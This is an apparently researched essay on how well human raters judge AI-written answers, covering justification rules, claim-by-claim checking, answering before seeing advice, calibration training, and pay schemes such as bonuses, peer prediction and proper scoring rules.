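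A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the right ones. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for demographic differences. However, the researchers did not change anyone's attitudes, so the result doesn't show that making raters more sceptical would make them more accurate. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference.

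### When only rejection takes work

Survey researchers have long seen people learn to avoid answers that trigger follow-up questions. A rater who has to justify only rejections has a similar reason to accept answers. A simple calculation shows how doubtful a rater can be and still accept an answer to avoid the extra work.

Let q be the rater's estimate of the chance that an answer is wrong, and v the amount of effort that a correct verdict is worth to them, in seconds. A reason takes them r seconds if they reject the answer and a seconds if they approve it. They will reject it if

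qv − r > (1 − q)v − a

which is the same as

q > ½ + (r − a) / 2v

Suppose a rater reads the answer about beans and vaguely remembers that vegetables are riskier to can than fruit. They are 65% sure that the answer is wrong. A correct verdict is worth two minutes of effort to them, and writing a reason for rejecting the answer takes one minute.

| Rule | How sure the rater must be before rejecting | Verdict at 65% |
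|---|---|---|
| No reason needed | 50% | Reject |
| Reason for rejection only | 75% | Approve |
| Reason for either verdict, one minute each | 50% | Reject |
| Reason for either verdict, but approval takes only 20 seconds | 67% | Approve |

When only rejections require a reason, the rater approves an answer that they think is probably wrong. Requiring a reason for either choice corrects this if both reasons take equal work. But a reason for approval is often easier to write, because the rater can repeat what the answer says ("boiling kills germs"). The form should therefore require equal work for either choice, such as finding a passage from an outside source about the claim the answer depends on.

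Having to justify approval could also change the rater's mind. Someone looking for a source that says 45 minutes is enough may come across the advice to use a pressure canner. But they may look only for evidence that supports the answer, as the confirmation bias in Recchia and colleagues' experiment suggests. A rater who is only 30% sure that the answer is wrong will approve it under all four rules unless they learn something new.

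Kutlu and colleagues considered asking for quotations only when workers called a page relevant. They decided against it partly because workers might then have favoured "not relevant" to save effort, although they did not test this.

A protocol can also require extra work from raters before their final verdict, whichever way they decide. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as an analysis of product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if an important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then gave a final rating.

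Identifying an assumption reduced over-reliance most, and it did not make the work feel more demanding. Combining the two exercises didn't help further and may have been harmful. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a developer shouldn't choose between the exercises by asking raters which they prefer. The errors were in plans rather than factual claims, and each task had a different kind of error, so the result may not hold for other kinds of answer.

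### Judging claims one at a time

Hosking and colleagues found that raters' general impression of an answer affected how they judged its facts. Asking for a separate verdict on each claim might prevent this. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested an interface that separates the claims but asks raters only to pick the better answer overall. It uses GPT-4 to split two answers into short claims, fades those less relevant to the question, and links similar claims in the two answers. Raters can still read the full texts.

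160 crowdworkers each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary display. They were 66.3% accurate with DxHF and 61.6% accurate without it, and comparisons with DxHF took 18 seconds longer on average. The accuracy gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers excluded people who had reported complete certainty.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. DxHF therefore made lay raters agree more with other lay raters, which doesn't show that they caught more false statements. The experiment used only ten pairs of answers, and the researchers removed questions that needed specialist knowledge, including how a rock turns into a crystal. One participant warned that people could analyse the claims without reading the whole text.

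Requiring a verdict on every claim creates another problem for long answers, because small error rates add up. Suppose raters reject 70% of false claims and 5% of true ones, their errors are independent, and the developer rejects any answer with at least one rejected claim.

| Claims in the answer | False acceptance, if one claim is false | False rejection, if all are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
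| 6 | 23% | 26% |
| 12 | 17% | 46% |

With 12 claims, raters reject almost half of the answers that are entirely correct. The fall in false acceptance is also partly illusory, because raters sometimes miss the false claim in an answer but reject a true one. Sending rejected claims to a second rater would catch many of these wrong rejections. But checking claims individually still won't reveal a misapplied rule, as in the hearsay example.

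### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking raters to commit first is meant to keep the model's answer from influencing their initial thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with photographs of meals. Crowdworkers had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with an explanation, and it identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

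Some of the 199 participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They either made their own choice and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. The researchers combined the results for these three designs, which did not differ significantly. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

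| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Three designs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, seeing its suggestion immediately lowered people's accuracy by 41 points, and the three designs recovered 19 of those points. People still did much better on these questions with no AI. The figures pool the three designs, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from answering first.

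People caught more of the AI's errors, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so accuracy on the questions it got right must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by 2.6 points. Answering first may therefore be worthwhile mainly where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

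People got better at finding the ingredient when the AI was wrong, whether or not they enjoyed demanding mental work. But only those who enjoyed it improved significantly at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

Newer experiments suggest that answering first offers people limited protection. In Recchia and colleagues' 2026 experiment, people became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers even after making a first estimate. Every group made a first estimate, so confidence might have risen even more without one.

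In Zhi and colleagues' essay experiment, also from 2026, people who had 30 minutes did better with late access to the model than with early access, but people who had ten minutes did worse with late access. Raters may therefore need enough time to form a useful view before they see the model's. They also need some knowledge of the subject. Someone who has never heard of botulism may answer that boiling is enough, then become more confident when the model agrees.

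Answering first is even harder when the question calls for a long answer. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an undated essay, discusses a similar choice in checking an AI judge's scores. People who see the score first tend to agree with it even when it is wrong. Grading first avoids this, but people then have to apply complicated criteria without help, and they may interpret them differently or overlook relevant information.

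The essay's alternative is to have experts list the facts that matter for each question and a language model look for those facts in the answers. For the question about beans, the list would include the risk of botulism and the need for a pressure canner. Most lay raters couldn't write that list, but an expert would have to write it only once, and lay raters could then compare any number of answers with it.

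## Training raters to know when they are likely to be wrong

A verdict is more useful if the rater also states how sure they are. If a rater approves the answer about beans with only 55% confidence, the developer knows that an expert should check it. This works only if raters are less confident when they are wrong, and researchers have tried several kinds of training that might help.

### Calibration and the Brier score

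Raters are calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, a calibrated rater who gives 100 verdicts with 75% confidence should get about 75 of them right.

| Stated confidence | Ana's verdicts | Correct | Ben's verdicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| 75% | 60 | 45 (75%) | 20 | 15 (75%) |
| 95% | 20 | 19 (95%) | 60 | 46 (77%) |

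Ana is perfectly calibrated. Ben is 95% confident in most of his verdicts, but only 77% of those are right. The Brier score measures the difference:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated confidence in a verdict, o is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it isn't, and N is the number of verdicts. Lower scores are better. At 95% confidence, a correct verdict adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025. Ana scores 0.172 and Ben 0.212. A third rater who also got 75 right but stated 75% confidence every time would score 0.188, better than Ben.

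That third rater would be perfectly calibrated but no help in finding errors, because their confidence never varies. They lack resolution, which is how much accuracy differs between confident and doubtful verdicts. If a is a rater's overall accuracy, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + a(1 − a)

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. Resolution is the average squared gap between accuracy at each level and overall accuracy. Ana's score is 0 − 0.016 + 0.188, and Ben's is 0.025 − 0.001 + 0.188.

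A developer can correct miscalibration without training raters. If past labels show that Ben is right 77% of the time when he says he is 95% sure, the developer can record 77% instead. But Ben would still be right 70% of the time when he is doubtful, almost as often as when he is confident. Training is therefore most valuable if it improves resolution.

### Passing uncertain answers to an expert

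Suppose the developer can pay an expert to judge a fifth of the answers, and the expert gets 19 of any 20 right.

| The 20 answers the expert judges | Rater's errors among them | Accuracy on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's least confident | 9 | 83% |
| Ben's least confident | 6 | 80% |
| A random selection | 5 | 79% |

Ana is no better than Ben at judging answers, but the expert's time is more useful when Ana chooses which verdicts the expert checks. If experts would get 94% right on their own, as in the earlier example, passing on Ana's least confident verdicts closes 42% of the gap to that accuracy with a fifth of the expert labels. The expert never sees 14 errors that Ben made with 95% confidence. These may well include the fluent falsehoods that a developer most wants to catch.

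Calibration matters more when a developer combines several raters' votes. If raters make independent errors, the best weight for each vote is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the rater is right. This weight is 2.94 at 95% confidence and 1.10 at 75%, so one rater who rejects an answer with 95% confidence outvotes two who approve it with 75% confidence. But if the first rater is Ben, who is right only 77% of the time when he reports 95% confidence, his vote should have a weight of only 1.19, and the two approvals should outweigh it. In Carro and colleagues' debate experiment, votes weighted by confidence were right slightly more often than a plain majority.

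Seeing an AI's answer can make raters' confidence a less reliable guide to their accuracy. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, a study of 1,364 people, participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 69% after they saw a language model's answer, but their average confidence rose from 67% to 78%. Among those who also saw the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% and average confidence from 69% to 85%. The gap between confidence and accuracy more than doubled in both groups.

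An AI's answer may also stop people from admitting that they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports on a 2026 experiment in which the model was usually wrong on the questions asked. Willingness to admit ignorance was 44% without the model and 3% with it. Raters this reluctant to admit ignorance would pass few answers to an expert. A developer could ask raters how well they know the subject before showing them the answer, and treat little knowledge as a second reason to involve an expert.

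### Three possible effects of training

Courses for people who use AI often mix three aims, which would lead a rater to treat the wrong answer about beans differently.

- Better detection of errors means that the rater learns something that exposes the mistake, such as that botulism spores can survive boiling. They reject the answer, and d′ rises.
- Better knowledge of their own limits means that the rater learns how often they are wrong about food safety. They may still approve the answer, but with 55% confidence, so it goes to an expert. Their Brier score improves even if d′ doesn't.
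- General distrust means that the rater learns that AI makes mistakes. They reject the answer, but they would also be more likely to reject a correct one. The criterion c falls, and d′ stays the same.

### Lessons about AI's weaknesses

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short lesson in a study of 36 pupils in their final year at Estonian schools. First, 19 pupils read a text about how ChatGPT works, what mistakes it makes and how to use it well, which took them 4.3 minutes on average. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. All the pupils then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a solution from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), and decided whether to use it. Half of the solutions were wrong.

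| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right solutions rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Correct decisions about using the solution | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The increase in wrongly rejected solutions was statistically significant, but the fall in wrongly accepted ones was not. From these averages, we calculate that c falls from 0.51 to 0.15, as we would expect from general distrust, and d′ falls from 0.73 to 0.37. Puppart and Aru doubt that distrust is the explanation, because it should also have made pupils reject more of the wrong solutions. But the study was too small to settle this, since its figures are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in wrong acceptances to a 13-point rise.

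The lesson didn't slow pupils' decisions or significantly change their confidence in their answers. Those who read it reported learning more than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations, which they may have already known. Puppart and Aru also cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance on AI advice and wrongful rejection of it.

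*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) also reports that AI literacy teaching improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

Simply telling people to be sceptical is less promising. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from a German research centre, describes two experiments in which people classified images with advice from an AI that got worse during the task. Urging them to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

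Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily make people better at judging their own performance. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. The comparison was between people who already differed in how much they knew, so it doesn't show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident.

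### Practice with examples and feedback

Two experiments tested practice at telling human writing from a model's. Participants judged who had written a text, not whether it was true.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, had crowdworkers read five stories, news articles or recipes, some written by people and some by GPT-3, now a very old model. They marked each text as "definitely" or "possibly" human or machine. Untrained workers did no better than guessing. The researchers then gave new groups one of three kinds of brief training:

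- instructions to look for repetition and factual mistakes, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style;
- three practice texts, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation;
- the same three texts, each paired with one from the other source, so that people could compare them.

| Training | Accuracy | "Definitely" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 49% |
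| Practice texts | 55% | 65% |
| Paired texts | 53% | 53% |

Each row covers 390 people. Only the practice texts improved accuracy significantly, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The practice texts also made people much more certain, with "definitely" verdicts rising by about 14 points and accuracy by only five. Three examples may have given people a theory about how machines write without showing them how often it is wrong.

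The practice texts did get people to pay more attention to content. In a sample of the reasons people gave, the share about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. A developer would want this change in raters who are swayed by polished prose, but paying attention to content won't help them spot a false claim if they don't know the facts.

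Longer practice produced a larger gain. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. A random half learned after each pair whether they had picked the human text. That half were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others, and improved as they went on. General distrust can't explain the gain, because every pair contained one text of each kind.

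Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. People with and without feedback were about equally confident on average. But when they chose the highest level of confidence, people without feedback were right less than half the time, while people with feedback were right much more often.

One reason may be that people started with a bad rule. Both groups were more likely to be right when they found the human text easier to read, which suggests that they took readability as a sign of a human author. Finding the human text easier to read multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 7.9 without feedback, but by only 3.4 with it. Raters who take fluency as a sign of truth might unlearn that in the same way, though they would need feedback on truth instead of authorship.

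### Showing people their own errors

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tried to teach people how good they were at a task. They gave 249 crowdworkers two sets of six multiple-choice logic questions. For each question, people chose an answer, saw an AI's advice and then made a final choice. The advice was right on four questions in each set. After each set, people estimated how many they had got right.

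Between the two sets, everyone answered four more questions. Half of the participants had a tutorial that gave the correct answer to each question and explained why any wrong answers were wrong. Of those in the tutorial group, the 87 who had misjudged their score on the first set were off by an average of 1.67 questions on that set and 1.14 on the second.

This improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysis selected people whose first estimates were wrong, and people selected for an unusually bad result tend to do better next time even without help. The same problem affects the more worrying finding that people who had underestimated themselves got 73% right before the tutorial and 55% afterwards. Many of them had probably been lucky on the first set, since 73% was well above the overall average of 57%. He and colleagues instead suggest that the tutorial made them overrate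 themselves or lose trust in the AI.

Comparing everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who didn't avoids this problem. On the second set, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or on how well people chose between the AI's advice and their own answer.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, had better results with the task of predicting someone's income from a short profile. They first tested three methods on 241 people without AI advice. One group had to say why their prediction might be wrong before stating their confidence. Another could bet part of a small bonus on each prediction. A third practised on 20 extra profiles, learning after each whether they had been too confident or not confident enough, and then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.

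People who received feedback, gave reasons or placed bets were all more accurate than people who had no such help. Feedback and giving reasons also improved calibration, but betting did not. Giving reasons made the task feel more demanding. The feedback group made 30 predictions before the main task, while the others made 10, so some of its gain may have come from the extra practice. People without help had the worst calibration, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the feedback and reasons groups rated theirs. Asking raters whether they judge themselves well is therefore a poor way to decide who needs training.

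When Ma and colleagues added AI advice in a later experiment, better calibration made people less likely to reject good advice but no less likely to accept bad advice. A study by He and colleagues suggests why, since people who overestimated themselves followed the AI less than others did. A rater who learns to doubt their own judgment may defer to the model unless the form gives them another option. This training should therefore come with an "unsure" button that sends the answer to an expert.

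### New subjects and later sessions

The best evidence that brief training can have lasting effects comes from forecasting. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a course on probability and common biases. They used four years of tournaments, sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which participants estimated the chances of political and economic events. The course took less than an hour, but trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters' scores. A 10% improvement would move Ben about halfway to Ana's score. Mellers and colleagues had earlier found that training in probability improved both calibration and resolution.

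Each tournament lasted most of a year and covered many subjects, so the benefit was not limited to one session or topic. But the forecasters were volunteers who could choose their questions, and they eventually learned whether they had been right. Raters usually work quickly on whatever they are given and never find out. They also read a fluent answer before making a judgment.

Nobody seems to have published a test of such a course for people who rate AI answers. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given raters item-by-item feedback on whether their verdicts on language models' answers matched reference labels, and then tested them without that feedback. Some studies come close. Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every question, and participants were still overconfident on MMLU, but the study had no group without feedback. In Jain and colleagues' later round,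 returning raters did better, which could be due to practice or to who chose to return.

Even if training works, a rater's calibration may not carry over to a better or worse model. The unaided raters in the earlier example approve 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The table shows how often their verdicts would be correct if those rates never changed.

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Approvals that are correct | Rejections that are correct |
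|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 78% | 63% |
| 90% | 93% | 31% |

Raters who learned on a model that was right 70% of the time should be 63% confident that a typical rejection is correct. If the developer switches to a model that is right 90% of the time, that confidence is twice as high as it should be, even though the raters' ability to judge answers hasn't changed. A change of subject could be worse, because their ability would change too. Someone who has learned that they are usually right about news stories may be just as confident about contract law.

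A developer can monitor how well raters' confidence matches their accuracy by mixing answers with known reference labels into their ordinary work. About 70 verdicts on these answers at one level of confidence would show how often a rater is right at that level, to within about ten percentage points either way. To test whether training helps, the developer could give a random half of the raters feedback on these answers. Several weeks later, both halves would judge answers on a new subject without feedback, and the developer would compare their Brier scores and their rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

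## Paying raters for accuracy

Developers can also use the hidden items that measure a rater's calibration to set the rater's pay. A flat fee gives raters no financial reason to check an answer. Developers can give them one in several ways, which reward different things.

| Scheme | What affects the rater's pay | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher flat pay | Nothing the rater does | A bigger budget |
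| Bonus for correct labels | Each correct label, or reaching a target | Reference labels for some items |
| Prize for the best raters | Being more accurate than other raters | Reference labels for some items |
| Penalty | Each wrong label | Reference labels for some items |
| Pay for agreement | Matching other raters' labels | Several labels for each item |
| Pay for honest confidence | How close the stated confidence is to the outcome | Reference labels and a confidence rating |

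### Deciding which labels are correct

Developers use raters because they lack reference labels for some answers, so they have to base pay on a labeled sample, usually the hidden test items. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these items need definite answers and should look like all the others, so that raters don't save their effort for them. They suggest picking the items on which a reward model is most certain, then having experts screen them.

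That method could fail on confident wrong answers. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested favoured wrong answers stated without a hedge, so a reward model might show high certainty on an item because it favours the wrong answer. The items it scores correctly with high certainty may also be too easy to show whether a rater can catch a subtle error. The tests should therefore include fluent wrong answers that experts have checked.

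Liu and colleagues asked 90 crowdworkers to choose the safer of two answers in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were hidden tests, and workers who got both right earned a £0.50 bonus on top of £1. Those workers were right on 92.2% of the other pairs, compared with 81.1% for workers who failed the tests. The gap was smaller (90.3% against 83.3%) in a version where the test pairs instructed workers to pick a particular answer. The experiment shows that hidden tests can help identify good raters, but it doesn't show whether the money made anyone more accurate, because everyone could earn the bonus.

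The mix of right and wrong answers among the test items also matters. Suppose a developer pays 10 cents for each correct label on 100 test items. The table uses the raters from the earlier example, who approve 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones when unaided.

| Raters | Pay if 90 of the answers are right | Pay if 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything unread | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| Unaided | $8.50 | $6.50 |
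| Protocol A (more suspicious) | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Protocol B (more discerning) | $8.80 | $8.00 |

If the tests reflect the output of a good model, a rater earns more by approving everything than by checking carefully under protocol B. Splitting the tests evenly between right and wrong answers fixes this, but suspicious raters then earn more than unaided ones. A developer therefore has to decide how much a missed error matters compared with a wrongful rejection, and set the payments accordingly.

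Experts could instead check a sample of each rater's ordinary labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How Humans Help LLMs* that on three of four preference datasets, experts would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater to tell careful raters from less careful ones. Many of the pairs were close in quality, so a careful rater and a careless one could easily give the same label. If each rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, experts would have to check roughly 10% to 50% of a week's labels, and the developer might as well hire them to do the labelling.

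Their cheaper alternative is to show raters some pairs twice and pay them for giving the same label both times. In their model, a rater judges a share η of the pairs with care and labels the rest at random. If δ measures how much careful judgments vary, then

P(same label twice) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ at 0.1, a rater who is careful on 80% of pairs repeats 86% of their labels, and one who is always careful repeats 95%. But careless raters often don't choose at random. A rater who always picks the more assertive answer would repeat almost every label and so earn more than the careful rater.

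### Paying for agreement

Paying raters to match each other has a similar weakness. Seven of ten raters preferred the wrong answer about canned beans, so a rater who knows about botulism would earn less on average by choosing the right one. The wrong answer earns the bonus 70% of the time if a rater must match one other rater from that population, and 84% of the time if they must match the majority of five others.

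Peer prediction schemes are meant to reward honest labels without using reference labels. A simple version pays raters for agreeing with each other on the same item, minus the agreement expected between their labels on different items. A rater who approves everything earns nothing, because their labels match another rater's as often on different items as on the same item.

Suppose 70% of answers are right and the unaided raters report their verdicts honestly. Two of them agree on the same item 73% of the time and on different items 69% of the time, so they are paid for a difference of about four points. Now suppose half of the answers sound assertive, and all the raters approve those and reject the rest. They always agree on the same item and agree half the time on different ones, a difference of 50 points. Judging by tone would earn them about 13 times as much as judging by truth, and they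 could do it without conspiring because they can all see the tone.

More sophisticated schemes offer better guarantees of honesty. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) points out that the usual guarantees assume raters value every extra point of score equally, an assumption that may fail when a developer converts scores into a fixed bonus. It proposes a scheme for two-option labels that doesn't need this assumption. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models instead of paid raters. It proves that honesty is the best strategy if everyone starts with the same beliefs, or if the pool is large and diverse. But a rater who sincerely believes a fluent but false answer is already being honest, so these guarantees don't protect against shared mistakes.

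### Paying for honest confidence

A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which raters expect to earn most by reporting their true confidence. One example is the quadratic rule, which is based on the Brier score. Let q be the stated confidence in a verdict, with o equal to 1 or 0 as before. With a maximum of $9,

payment = 9 × [1 − (o − q)²]

If the rater's true chance of being right is p, the expected payment is

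9 × [p(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p)(1 − q²)] = 9 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²]

Only the last term depends on what the rater reports. It costs them money whenever q differs from p, so the best report is q = p.

Wen and colleagues used a different rule for their programming raters. They paid $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, they paid $4 and $2, and at 50% they paid $2 either way. If the verdict has probability p of being correct, the expected payments in dollars are 1 + 8p, 2 + 2p and 2.

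| True chance of being right | Wen and colleagues' rule: report 50% | Report 75% | Report 100% | Quadratic rule: report 50% | Report 75% | Report 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.00 | $3.00 | $5.00 | $6.75 | $6.19 | $4.50 |
| 75% | $2.00 | $3.50 | $7.00 | $6.75 | $7.31 | $6.75 |
| 95% | $2.00 | $3.90 | $8.60 | $6.75 | $8.21 | $8.55 |

Under Wen and colleagues' payment rule, raters earned most by claiming certainty, even if they had no idea which verdict was right. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a proper scoring rule, say they wanted to discourage answers of 50%, and warn against treating the confidence ratings as probabilities. The verdicts are still usable because raters earned most by choosing the one they thought more likely to be right. But the rater who reported certainty about a program that failed most of its tests had a financial reason to do so.

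The rule's one advantage was that it gave raters more reason to keep testing. If another few minutes of testing would raise a rater's chance of being right from 60% to 80%, the extra work was worth $1.60, compared with $0.72 under the quadratic rule. The quadratic rule also barely penalizes small overstatements of confidence. A rater who is right 75% of the time but reports 85% loses only nine cents per verdict. No payment rule can make people report doubts they don't have, which may be why letting people bet on their predictions did not improve calibration in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

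### When bonuses improve crowd work

The most detailed evidence on bonuses comes from ordinary crowd work done before language models were common. Ho, Suri and colleagues (*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, 2015) ran experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks. Workers earned $0.50 per task, and some could earn a $1 bonus for good work.

| Task | Target for the bonus | Effect of the bonus | Did people who took longer do better? |
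|---|---|---|---|
| Find 20 typos in an article | 75% of the typos other workers found | 1.3 more typos found | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute |
| Say whether 20 pairs of pictures are identical | 80% correct | Significantly more correct answers | Yes, by 0.17 answers per minute |
| Copy out handwriting | 90% of words correct | No significant effect | No |
| Transcribe heavily accented speech | 80%, 85% or 90% of words correct | No significant effect | No |

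Workers who copied handwriting were already 95.2% accurate without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. Those who transcribed speech were only 75.4% accurate, but trying harder apparently didn't help them make out the words. It probably wouldn't help lay raters judge a point of law either.

Larger bonuses worked better on the typo task. A five-cent bonus had little or no effect, and across the amounts tested, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found. The target mattered less, as long as it seemed achievable. Asking for 25% or 75% of the typos other workers found produced similar gains, although the gain at 25% was not quite statistically significant. Asking for 100% did not help significantly, perhaps because some workers gave up.

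Small bonuses may explain why some earlier incentives had little effect. Ho and colleagues note that Shaw and colleagues compared 14 incentive schemes in 2011 and found little difference in the quality of work, but the bonuses were only $0.03 on top of $0.30. Four of the schemes tied pay to performance, and only one of these differed significantly from the control. That scheme penalised workers for disagreeing with others, which is risky when most raters find the same falsehood convincing.

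Higher flat pay also worked in Ho and colleagues' experiments. Giving everyone the extra dollar improved proofreading as much as the bonus did, but it cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97. The researchers think workers on this site fear that a client will reject poor work and refuse to pay, so even a flat fee feels partly conditional. When the researchers promised to pay anyone who found at least one typo, workers on flat pay found 1.3 to 1.5 fewer typos. Raising flat pay may therefore improve accuracy less when raters' pay is already guaranteed.

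Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot with fixed pay before offering a bonus. If raters who take longer do better, effort improves performance on the task and a bonus may help. As with other data where raters choose how long to spend, though, randomly assigning time limits would be a better test.

### Bonuses for checking AI output

Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95, for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The offer did not meaningfully change their accuracy or how many of the AI's errors they missed.

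The researchers suggest two explanations. Participants may already have been doing their best, so ability was what limited their accuracy. Some had sent messages saying they were motivated, and people often spent longer on each table than expected. Alternatively, the prize may have been too small or seemed out of reach. Someone with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5p, about 4% of their basic pay. By comparison, the five-cent bonus that had little effect on Ho and colleagues' proofreaders was worth 10%.

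A larger bonus that everyone could earn would help to separate the explanations. For example, a randomly chosen group might get £2 for judging at least six of the seven scored tables correctly. If their accuracy rose, the original prize was probably inadequate. If they spent longer without becoming more accurate, ability was probably the limit. The kinds of error they caught would also help to distinguish the two, because extra care should expose a wrong digit more easily than a misunderstood reporting rule. Beck and colleagues' data on time don't show which explanation is right. Time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated overall, but people who took longer were more accurate once the researchers controlled for factors such as age and attitudes to AI.

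Jain and colleagues tested a more generous bonus. Crowdworkers could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they checked at least six AI-written sentences and were right on at least 80% of them. Without an assistant, people offered the bonus were 68.9% accurate on the uncertain sentences, compared with 67.3% for people not offered it, not a significant difference. On the sentences that the AI rater had got wrong, which people also found harder, accuracy rose from about 61% to 67%. That gain was only just significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons.

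The bonus did not stop people from following the assistant's wrong verdicts when they saw its reasoning. This is some evidence that money alone can't overcome a persuasive explanation. But everyone in the study earned an hourly rate and was told to put quality before quantity, so they already had little reason to rush. A bonus might do more for raters who earn a fixed amount per label.

Penalties for wrong answers have had a limited effect too. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested them in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, using questions about small visual details in films, which the model almost always got wrong. In some groups, people gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, so answering made sense only if they were more than 50% likely to be right.

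In the version closest to labelling, with 853 people, the model's answer appeared automatically. The payments raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, and the share of questions people declined from 1% to 7%. People who had the same payments but no AI advice declined 39% of questions. Those who saw the advice would have earned more by declining every question. Participants answered questions rather than labelling a model's answers, and the model was much worse than the models raters usually see. Even so, the experiment shows that people may follow bad advice when it costs them money.

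Bonuses can also make people distrust an AI too much. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses that encouraged people to solve tasks themselves. When the bonus was available regardless of the AI's confidence, reliance on the AI's advice fell from 0.505 to 0.130. On tasks where the AI was better than people, reliance fell from 0.734 to 0.297, so people rejected help that would have made them more accurate. One participant said they would tend to solve a task themselves for the bonus even if the AI was right. With a more selective bonus, reliance on those tasks fell only to 0.523. A developer should therefore pay for correct verdicts, not for disagreeing with the model or redoing the work.

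Paying raters for accuracy can most plausibly reduce false acceptance caused by lack of effort. A bonus might persuade a rater to look up how to can green beans, and a few minutes of reading would expose the mistake. But it won't help them determine whether a bystander was still under stress 40 minutes after a crash. If a rater has no better way to judge an answer than by its tone, a bonus won't give them one, even if it makes them want to be accurate. Wen and colleagues' programming raters could earn $9 for a correct verdict and had the tools to run the code, yet they approved almost half of the trained model's wrong programs.
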